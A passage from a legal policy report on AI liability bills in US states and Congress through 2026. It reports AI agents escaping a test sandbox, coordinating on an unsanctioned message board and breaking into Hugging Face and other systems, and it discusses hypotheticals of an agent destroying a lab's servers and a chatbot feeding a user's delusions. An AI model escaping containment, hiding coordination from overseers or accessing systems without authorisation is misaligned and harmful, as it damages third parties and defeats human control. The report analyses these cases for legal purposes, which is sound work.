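The laboratory would have had a strong claim, because breaking into a stranger's servers is a crime when a person does it and the laboratory was not a user. It would not have needed to find out what tests the developer had run or identify a precaution the developer had skipped. The claim would have been weakest on the last condition. If the software company could reasonably have anticipated that its agent would use any password it found, the developer would not have been strictly liable, and the laboratory would have had to prove negligence.

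Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who supported the bill, told What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site, that developers of "powerful but poorly controlled" systems put innocent people at risk and that current law does not always hold them accountable. He argues more broadly that negligence law is limited because courts are badly placed to decide whether a developer should have spent more on safety research or waited a year before releasing its model. Those decisions may matter most when nobody knows how to make a system safe. Under strict liability, the developer has to weigh them itself, because it pays for accidents whether or not it was negligent.

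This does not work for a disaster larger than the developer could pay for. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, and that developers carry insurance. Suppose a flaw in a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage and a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident first. The expected loss from the larger disaster is $100 million, which the developer can mostly ignore because it would be bankrupt. If a court added $10 billion of punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected cost would rise by 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million, the same as the expected loss it had been ignoring.

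The punitive award would be a thousand times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the harm will satisfy the Constitution. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The Rhode Island bill included neither the punitive damages nor the insurance requirement, so it would have worked best for accidents whose damages developers could pay.

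BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists the Senate's version as dead on 20 June 2025, without a vote in the full chamber. The sponsors tried again in February 2026 with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which dropped the computing thresholds and the requirement that the victim be a non-user. The new bill would let users who had behaved responsibly bring a claim, and anyone who fine-tuned a model, including a two-person start-up, would count as a developer.

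TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the new bill. In its written testimony, Gilrein (2026) called strict liability for AI "unprecedented and inappropriate" and argued that the law normally applies it only to inherently dangerous activities. Rhode Island would have been an outlier among US states, but strict liability is less unusual than Gilrein suggests, since employers already face a form of it and the EU has just extended another form to software. Gilrein's objection is stronger against the 2026 bill than it would have been against the first, because the 2026 bill extended the rule from a handful of very large companies to almost anyone who trains or adapts a model.

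The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), speaking for more than 6,000 businesses, also opposed the bill. Its letter described the bill as covering "certain" models and harm to non-users, a description that fits the 2025 version better.

The oddest change in the 2026 bill, H 8052, would have helped developers, and neither objection addresses it. The bill would have turned the human standard of care from a defence to strict liability only, as it was in 2025, into an "absolute defense" to all liability, including under existing law. Suppose a program reads scans as well as a careful radiologist but misses a tumour that a cheap, known fix would have let it catch. Today the patient could sue the developer for not making the fix. Under H 8052 the developer could have defeated that claim by showing that the program had performed as well as a careful human. As AI systems overtake people at more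 jobs, this defence could become worth more to developers than the strict liability would cost them.

Rhode Island's H8052 was still in committee in April 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). Weil has also worked with New York lawmakers on legislation to increase developers' liability, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). In Illinois, a more conventional bill, *SB3590* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would let people sue AI developers for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken warranties. It had reached a subcommittee on AI and social media by February.

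### California rules out one defence

California did pass one measure about victims' lawsuits, AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to AI of any size and to ordinary claims such as negligence, so it covers both frontier developers and deployers.

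AB 316 probably changes little. An AI system is not a legal person that could take the blame, and courts were already unlikely to excuse a company because its product had acted by itself. The law still allows other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If an agent broke into a laboratory to save on storage and the laboratory sued in California, the developer could not blame the agent for acting by itself. It could still make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. AB 316 does not create a duty, and the laboratory would still have to prove carelessness. The law's main value may be in settlement talks, where a defendant has one fewer argument to frighten a victim with.

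### Bills to protect developers from liability

Other legislators wanted to protect developers from lawsuits in return for safety measures. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI systems. In the bill's early form, a developer could have used certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of private oversight, backed the bill, but it did not become law that year. Developers would have chosen their own certifiers, giving certifiers a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing state approval would have had to be strong enough to outweigh that incentive.

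Under Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a frontier developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until it released the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments. These conditions would not apply if the developer did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

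The shield covered only critical harms, which meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it. A careless developer whose model destroyed $999 million of property could have owed all of it, but at $1 billion it would have owed nothing. The laboratory could still have sued over its $40 million. The shield would have removed claims for critical harms altogether. A limit on liability can be defended for losses that no company could pay, but it normally leaves the company paying something.

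OpenAI supported the bill, and a spokesperson said its approach reduced serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil told Munis that the bill was "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said it would be very hard to prove that a company had intentionally caused harm with AI.

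The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought the bill was unlikely to pass. Its policy director, quoted in Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026), said that 90 percent of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The bill was narrower than the poll question because it applied only to catastrophes, but that limit seems very unlikely to win voters over.

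In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that it did not support the safe harbour. It said it had been "silent" on that provision and that some people had taken this as an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes the newsletter Transformer, which described this as apparent backtracking. That seems fair, since the safe harbour was the bill's main provision. The Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), shows three extended deadlines and no committee vote. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, where it had started.

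OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It follows the California and New York model, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also requires yearly outside audits from 2028, which California and New York had both dropped from their bills. NetChoice and other technology trade groups argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the auditors only have to check whether a company follows its own framework, and have until 2028 to prepare.

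An earlier version, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, according to Munis. The enacted law omits that provision. It also creates no private right of action, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Its "safe harbour" lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard but does not protect them from victims' lawsuits.

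### Florida's proposal for criminal liability

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed going further than any of these states, with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products "aid or abet" crimes. The proposal followed a criminal investigation into the use of ChatGPT by the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reports that the man had asked the chatbot when the campus was busiest and how many victims it would take to attract media attention.

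According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, companies that own, control or distribute the product could be liable, including those with "practical control" over its design, training or safety settings. That would cover a frontier developer even if another company ran the chatbot. Possible penalties include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. For a large developer, suspension in a state of 23 million people could cost far more than the $1 million penalties in the disclosure laws.

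How much of a threat this is depends on what a company would have to know or intend, which the attorney general's office did not specify, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Aiding a crime normally requires intending to help it. If Florida kept that rule, prosecutors could hardly ever convict a developer, because developers are unaware of most of their users. If the state instead punished a company whenever its chatbot had answered a criminal's questions, the law would be harsher than strict liability in tort, and developers would have reason to make their chatbots refuse any question about guns, chemicals or crowds. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) predicts close legal scrutiny, including over free speech and privacy.

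A rule based on recklessness would fall between these. It could cover a company that saw its model help plan attacks during testing and released it anyway. Uthmeier seemed to have such a rule in mind when he asked how much executives had known about the chatbot's behaviour, but in September there was no draft bill. Florida's legislators cannot consider one until March 2027 unless the governor calls a special session.

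## 2023 to mid-2026: liability and immunity bills in the US Congress

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, so Congress could have replaced differing state rules with a single national one. Between June 2023 and June 2026, its members produced three bills and two discussion drafts that would have affected who pays when AI causes harm. Three would have made developers easier to sue, and one would have protected them from some lawsuits. The other would have left nearly all lawsuits unaffected but stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. None had become law by mid-2026.

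### Section 230 and AI output

The earliest bill concerned Section 230 of the Communications Act. This section, which Congress added in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook's owner, Meta.

Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for content it helped to create. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. An appeals court applied this test to Roommates.com, a roommate-finding site. It held that the site was immune for a text box where users described the roommate they wanted, but not for search tools that limited listings by sex, sexual orientation or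 the presence of children.

Chatbots are hard to fit into this scheme. A developer could argue that the user supplies the prompt, other people wrote the training data, and the model only recombines the two. Courts have protected search engines on similar grounds for the extracts they display and the search terms they suggest. But a model generates its own sentences, which sometimes contain invented facts that nobody has written before. The Congressional Research Service expected the outcome to vary with the product and the legal claim. A developer would have a much better argument for immunity if its chatbot quoted a newspaper's libel than if the chatbot made the libel up.

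Much of the prominent commentary has been unfavourable to developers. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that the law would not be a defence for content that ChatGPT creates. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during oral argument, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. The law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out that if developers were immune, a person libelled by a chatbot would have nobody to sue.

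Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) also quotes Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, who thinks developers at least partly create what their chatbots write. But Miers finds it hard to justify liability when a user has deliberately got around reasonable safeguards, and expects generative AI will eventually need its own kind of immunity. The think tank ITIF wanted more protection. Its *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) urged Congress to extend Section 230 to AI-generated content so that a flood of lawsuits would not stifle innovation.

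Courts had not settled this question by October 2025. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, had by then tried several defences in one lawsuit without invoking Section 230. The dispute matters most for claims about what a chatbot wrote. It would probably not affect the laboratory in the earlier example, because a company whose servers an AI agent destroyed would be suing over the damage rather than anything the agent published.

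### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2023

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 1993*, 2023) on 14 June 2023. The bill would have removed Section 230's protection against any claim or criminal charge whose underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by an online service. It would have kept only the protection for services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

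The bill would have created no new grounds for suing, so a person libelled by a chatbot would still have had to prove libel. If Cox was right about the existing law, the bill would have changed little for chatbot developers, except that people suing them would no longer have had to argue that point.

The bill could have mattered more to other websites. If a customer wrote a libellous restaurant review and the website's AI tool corrected the spelling, the restaurant could have said that its claim involved the use of generative AI, even though the tool added nothing to the libel. The website might then have lost a defence it would have had if the tool had not been used.

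Opponents had a point when they called the bill sweeping. A coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders on 11 December 2023 that it threatened free expression, content moderation and innovation (R Street Institute, 2023). The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree on regulation, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The R Street Institute's article *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* warned that the bill could stop "the next digital revolution before it starts". That seems overstated, since the industry has grown enormously while it has been unclear whether Section 230 protects it.

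Two days after the letter, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Washington Examiner, *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz*, 2023). The bill never left committee and died when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025 (BillTrack50, *US S1993*).

### The RISE Act: immunity when a professional uses the tool

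Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on 12 June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would have exempted a developer from liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" used the product to serve a client. Learned professionals are licensed, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgement, so doctors, lawyers and financial advisers would often qualify. The bill did not cover consumers who used a chatbot directly, or self-driving cars.

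To get this protection, a developer had to publish two documents before release and keep them up to date:

- a model card, describing the product's training data sources, test methods, performance, limits and safeguards;
- a model specification, containing the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden system prompts, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to human raters.

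The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and had to justify each redaction in writing. It also had to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and appropriate uses. These conditions go beyond what California's SB 53 requires in some respects, but meeting them was voluntary. A developer could have kept its system prompts secret and remained open to lawsuits.

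Suppose a doctor uses an AI product to check a patient's prescriptions, and it misses a dangerous combination of drugs that injures the patient. If the developer had known about this weakness for two months without updating its documents, it would have lost its immunity, because the bill allowed 30 days for updates and the missing warning led to the injury. If the developer had published the weakness on time, the patient could have sued only the doctor, even if a careful developer would have fixed the product. And if the doctor had reasonably relied on the product, the patient might have recovered nothing.

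The bill would still have allowed lawsuits over recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation and anything outside professional use. For covered errors, it would have overridden state law, including ordinary negligence law.

Sen. Cynthia Lummis argued that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). She denied that the bill gave "blanket immunity" and described professionals as ultimately responsible for their advice. Holding professionals responsible works well when they can check the output, as a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, but less well when they bought the tool because it detects things that people miss.

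The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day Lummis introduced it. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows it still in that committee, and Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists only Lummis as a sponsor.

### The AI LEAD Act: a federal right to sue

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a bill to treat AI systems as products. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's press release, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car whose maker a parent can sue. The bill followed a hearing at which three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children.

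The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would have settled the American legal dispute over whether software is a product, at least for claims under the bill. Its definition of an AI system covered software that makes or assists predictions, recommendations or decisions by almost any computational method. This would have included frontier models, a bank's scoring formula and perhaps a complex spreadsheet. The bill set no minimum size for the system or the company.

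A developer would have been liable on any of four grounds:

| Ground | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Defective design | The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, and this caused the harm |
| Failure to warn | The developer did not take reasonable care over instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm |
| Express warranty | The product did not match a specific promise the developer had made, and this caused the harm |
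| Unreasonably dangerous defect | The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed, even if used or misused in a foreseeable way, and the defect caused the harm |

Under the bill, a victim claiming a design defect normally had to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect, without proof of exactly what had gone wrong, if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence claims. "Design" included the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour by the product, so a developer could not have argued that nobody had designed the model to behave badly.

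In a failure-to-warn claim, the victim would have had to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers would not have had to warn of obvious risks, but courts would have presumed that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18.

The fourth ground was strict liability, which would have applied even to a developer that had "exercised all possible care". Its effect would have depended on how courts interpreted "defective", which the bill did not define. If a court had let victims use this ground to challenge a model's whole design, they could have avoided proving that a reasonable alternative existed, and the rule would have been close to the EU's. Under the usual American approach, which reserves strict liability for manufacturing defects, the fourth ground would have added little for software.

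#### Who would have paid, and who could have sued

Deployers would usually have paid nothing. They would have been liable as developers only if they deliberately misused the system or substantially modified it by changing its purpose, function or design in a way the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A deployer could have asked the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was present and solvent. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would have taken its place and could later have tried to recover the money. A company using a model from an obscure foreign developer would therefore have taken on that developer's liability. Before releasing a product in the United States, foreign developers would also have had to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers.

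The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court for damages, injunctions and lawyers' fees, and the US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties of an unstated amount. Companies seem to have no right to sue. The bill's definition of a claimant includes corporations, and its main section's heading mentions harm to a "business or consumer", but the clause that creates the right to sue lists only officials and individuals. This may have been a drafting mistake, but it would have left the laboratory with only state negligence law.

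The bill would also have voided terms in a developer's contracts with deployers or users that waived rights, ruled out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limited liability. That appears to cover clauses that require private arbitration or forbid class actions. It is less clear whether a developer could still have required its customers to reimburse it for damages, since such a clause changes who finally pays rather than what the victim can claim.

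Under the bill, victims would have had four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, with the period paused for children. The bill would have applied to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says this raises concerns about fairness and due process. A company would have been judged under different rules from those in force when it priced and tested its product. The EU's new rules are not retroactive in this way.

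The bill would have overridden state law only where the two conflicted, and states could still have adopted stronger protections. A developer could therefore have faced both federal and state claims over the same accident.

Barnes & Thornburg also thinks that classing AI systems as products would have ruled out a Section 230 defence. But the bill's text never mentions Section 230, and a developer could still have argued that a particular claim was about words someone else had supplied.

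#### One claim under the bill

Suppose the teacher in the earlier example, who developed psychosis after months of talking to a companionship app, lived in Ohio rather than Slovakia, lost $15,000 in pay and owed $45,000 for treatment.

He could have sued both the app company and the frontier developer whose model it used, since each would have counted as a developer. To support a claim about the design, he might have pointed to a rival model, already on sale when the app launched, that stopped agreeing with users who showed signs of delusion. To support a claim about warnings, he would have looked for earlier reports of similar cases. He could also have relied on any promise in the app's advertising that it was safe for people under stress.

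Causation would have been as hard to prove as in Europe. The inference from circumstances would not have helped much, because psychosis often occurs without any defective product. He also could not have relied on the EU directive's presumptions about causation, although American rules on exchanging evidence before trial would probably have given him the developers' test results.

The AI LEAD Act would have given the frontier developer a weaker defence than it would have in Slovakia, where it could probably blame the app's design if the app company had told the model always to agree with users. Under the Act, a developer that let customers write their own instructions would have struggled to argue that such an instruction was an unanticipated modification. On the fourth ground, a modification would have protected the developer only if it was the sole cause of the harm.

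He could have claimed for distress as well as the $60,000, and the distress claim would not have required a diagnosis. Recovering his lawyers' fees might have mattered more, because Americans normally pay their own lawyers even when they win, and the expert evidence and legal work in a case about how a model behaves could easily cost more than $60,000.

The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act would have treated the three victims in these examples as follows:

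| Victim | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | New federal claim against both companies | No effect, because no professional was serving him |
| The patient whose doctor used the prescription checker | New federal claim against the developer | No claim against a developer that met the conditions, unless it was reckless or dishonest |
| The laboratory | Apparently no federal claim, but state claims survive | No effect, because the retailer is not a learned professional |

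The AI LEAD Act had five sponsors by June 2026, but BillTrack50 lists no action on it after the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced.

### The case against AI-specific liability

Eleven days before Durbin and Hawley introduced their bill, Lyons (2025) argued in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that AI needs no liability rules of its own. A job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm, so in Lyons's view the law should address the discrimination rather than the tool. Lyons wrote that "the fault is with the law" if AI exposes a kind of decision that the law does not adequately cover.

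Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expects special rules to discourage companies from using AI in medicine, hiring and lending. Lyons argues that a well-made system in these fields could be less biased than the people it replaces and is easier to test and correct. The rules would also favour large companies, which can afford the audits, lawyers and insurance that start-ups and charities cannot. Lyons prefers Utah's approach, under which a company cannot excuse a breach of consumer law by blaming its AI but faces no extra penalty for having used it.

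Lyons was writing mainly about laws on deployers, such as Colorado's duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and the argument is strongest there. It fits the AI LEAD Act less well, because Hawley's comparison with a toy car was also an appeal to treat like cases alike, and existing law is hard to apply consistently while courts disagree about whether software is a product. But a bill that only extended ordinary product law would not have needed to cover past harm or void so many contracts. Consistency is also an argument against the RISE Act, which would have protected the maker of a faulty AI product when the maker of a faulty scalpel had no such protection.

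The worry about small companies seems justified for the AI LEAD Act, which made no allowance for company size. Its supporters had interests too. Durbin and Hawley's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists among the bill's endorsers the American Association for Justice, which represents lawyers who bring injury claims.

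### Overriding state law

From 2025 on, Congress focused more on whether states could regulate AI at all. On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). The moratorium applied to any state law or regulation "regulating" AI models or systems, according to the text quoted by Inside Global Tech.

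It was unclear whether the proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws would have blocked lawsuits by injured people. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that it would bar even wrongful-death claims, because the Supreme Court has read "regulating" to include judge-made law. The *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* shows that the text also named "civil liability" among the requirements states could not impose. But the text exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. Ordinary negligence law meets that test, so most negligence claims would probably have survived. The moratorium would still have blocked measures aimed at AI developers, such as Rhode Island's strict-liability bill.

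Developers would still have raised the moratorium as a defence. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) predicted that the exemption would open "a wide front" of disputes over its meaning. For example, it was unclear what would count as comparable to a chatbot if nothing else holds a conversation.

In June the Senate Commerce Committee proposed withholding federal broadband money from states that regulated AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version with more exemptions. Mind Matters (2025) reported that it spared common-law doctrines only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate" burden on AI. That condition was the most direct threat to ordinary tort claims in any version, because a developer facing a large verdict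 could have argued that the burden was disproportionate. Seventeen Republican governors had asked the Senate to remove the provision. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

President Trump continued the effort without Congress in December 2025, when he said he would withhold broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration judged to be holding back American dominance, Insurance Journal reported. The threat put pressure on state legislatures but did not stop anyone from suing. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave room for general laws, such as those on fraud and the protection of children and consumers.

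#### Blackburn's draft

Blackburn had released a draft of nearly 300 pages two days earlier, on 18 March. The draft's liability rules closely resemble the AI LEAD Act's. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes negligence, strict-liability and warranty claims against developers, and against deployers that substantially modified or deliberately misused a product. The draft would also have created a duty of care for chatbots and repealed Section 230 entirely after two years, for social media as well as AI. Advanced AI developers that refused to take part in federal evaluations could have owed at least $1 million a day.

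Blackburn's draft aimed in part to replace the patchwork of state rules, but it preserved "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". An injured person could therefore have kept every state tort claim and gained federal ones. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reported that Blackburn had not yet formally introduced the draft and described it as unlikely to advance in its current form.

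#### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors for twice-yearly examinations. Fines for breaking the disclosure rules could reach $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

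In return, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The ban expressly excludes common-law remedies, general laws and laws on how people use AI, according to the official *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. People could still have sued the laboratory for negligence. The draft protected only auditors from damages claims, and nobody could have sued them for losses caused by a model they had audited.

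The draft might still have blocked new liability laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded, and to strike down any law that a company could obey only by changing how it develops its models. A strict liability law for developers arguably qualifies, since much of its purpose is to change how they train and test models. On that reading, a judge could have held a developer liable for careless training under the common law, but a state legislature could not have put the same rule in a statute.

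| Proposal | What it would have done to state law | Ordinary tort claims |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked AI laws for ten years | Probably safe, after litigation |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Blocked many AI laws for five years | At risk if the burden on AI was "undue or disproportionate" |
| RISE Act, June 2025 | Overrode claims over errors in professional use | Blocked for developers that qualified |
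| White House framework, March 2026 | Asked Congress to override cumbersome AI laws | Probably safe, as general law |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Overrode some conflicting laws | Preserved |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Blocked laws on model development for three years | Preserved, except against auditors |

### Why none of them passed

Most bills in Congress fail without a vote, so it is unsurprising that the RISE Act did not receive one. Steptoe's tracker of selected AI bills listed only one that had become law by February 2026, an act against publishing sexual images without consent. The two discussion drafts had not reached the stage at which a committee could vote on them.

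Liability also split the Republicans, who controlled both chambers from January 2025. Hawley and Blackburn wanted more lawsuits against technology companies, Lummis wanted fewer, and Cruz had blocked Hawley's bill and led the push for a moratorium. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Durbin could not make up for the lack of united Republican support, because Democrats were in the minority on the Judiciary Committee and did not set its agenda.

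Preemption, by contrast, had the president's support but needed some Democratic votes, because most bills outside the budget process need 60 votes in the Senate. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had also opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in November 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The Obernolte–Trahan draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption to win over Democrats, but the House Democratic Commission on AI rejected it within hours. The consumer group Public Citizen complained that the draft would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

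The Information Technology Industry Council praised the draft, but other industry groups, labour groups and civil society groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

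Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was so broad. The exchange did not cover developers' liability to injured people. Democrats could have asked for something like the AI LEAD Act in return for preemption, but Trahan had settled for disclosure and audits.

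## July to December 2026: AI agent break-ins and the new push for liability in Washington

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI was running many copies of advanced models in parallel in what should have been an isolated environment, and the agents got out.

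OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, then investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had carried out the attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

Over the next two months, developers disclosed more break-ins. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley mentioned attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, and several companies and universities, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) names Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies whose models had carried out hacks, and writes that such incidents had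 become "seemingly routine" within weeks.

The first bills after the attack did not concern liability. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to shut them down and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Neither provision would compensate a company that agents had already attacked.

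### Why hacking law did not fit

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Johnson explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so it would be hard to find a person there who had that knowledge.

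Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The substitution matters legally because a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of its business. Courts treat the employee's intention as the company's. An AI agent is not a legal person, so courts have no intention to attribute to the company. Rhode Island's 2025 strict-liability bill would have had courts presume intention, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains no such rule.

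Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, was more willing to use the law, at least for later incidents. He thought the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they might, but that this would be hard to claim after several break-ins.

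That probably goes too far for a criminal case, because the CFAA requires knowledge about a particular intrusion. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will hit pedestrians, but it does not knowingly hit any of them. Kajunju's argument works much better in a negligence case, where the victim only has to show that the developer should have foreseen the risk.

The CFAA also lets some victims sue, but they can sue only someone who has violated it, so they face the same problem as prosecutors. The law does not allow civil claims under it for the negligent design of software.

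Hugging Face would therefore have to rely mainly on ordinary negligence law. In one respect it is better placed than the medical laboratory in the earlier example, whose servers a retailer's AI agent entered and destroyed. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so it could not blame a deployer. Product liability would help little, because the agents escaped from a test, not from a product on sale. Even the AI LEAD Act apparently gave companies no right to sue, although *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, presents it as a way to sue when an AI system causes harm. If Hugging Face's losses were mostly the cost of investigating and cleaning up, a court might treat them as purely economic losses, which negligence law seldom covers.

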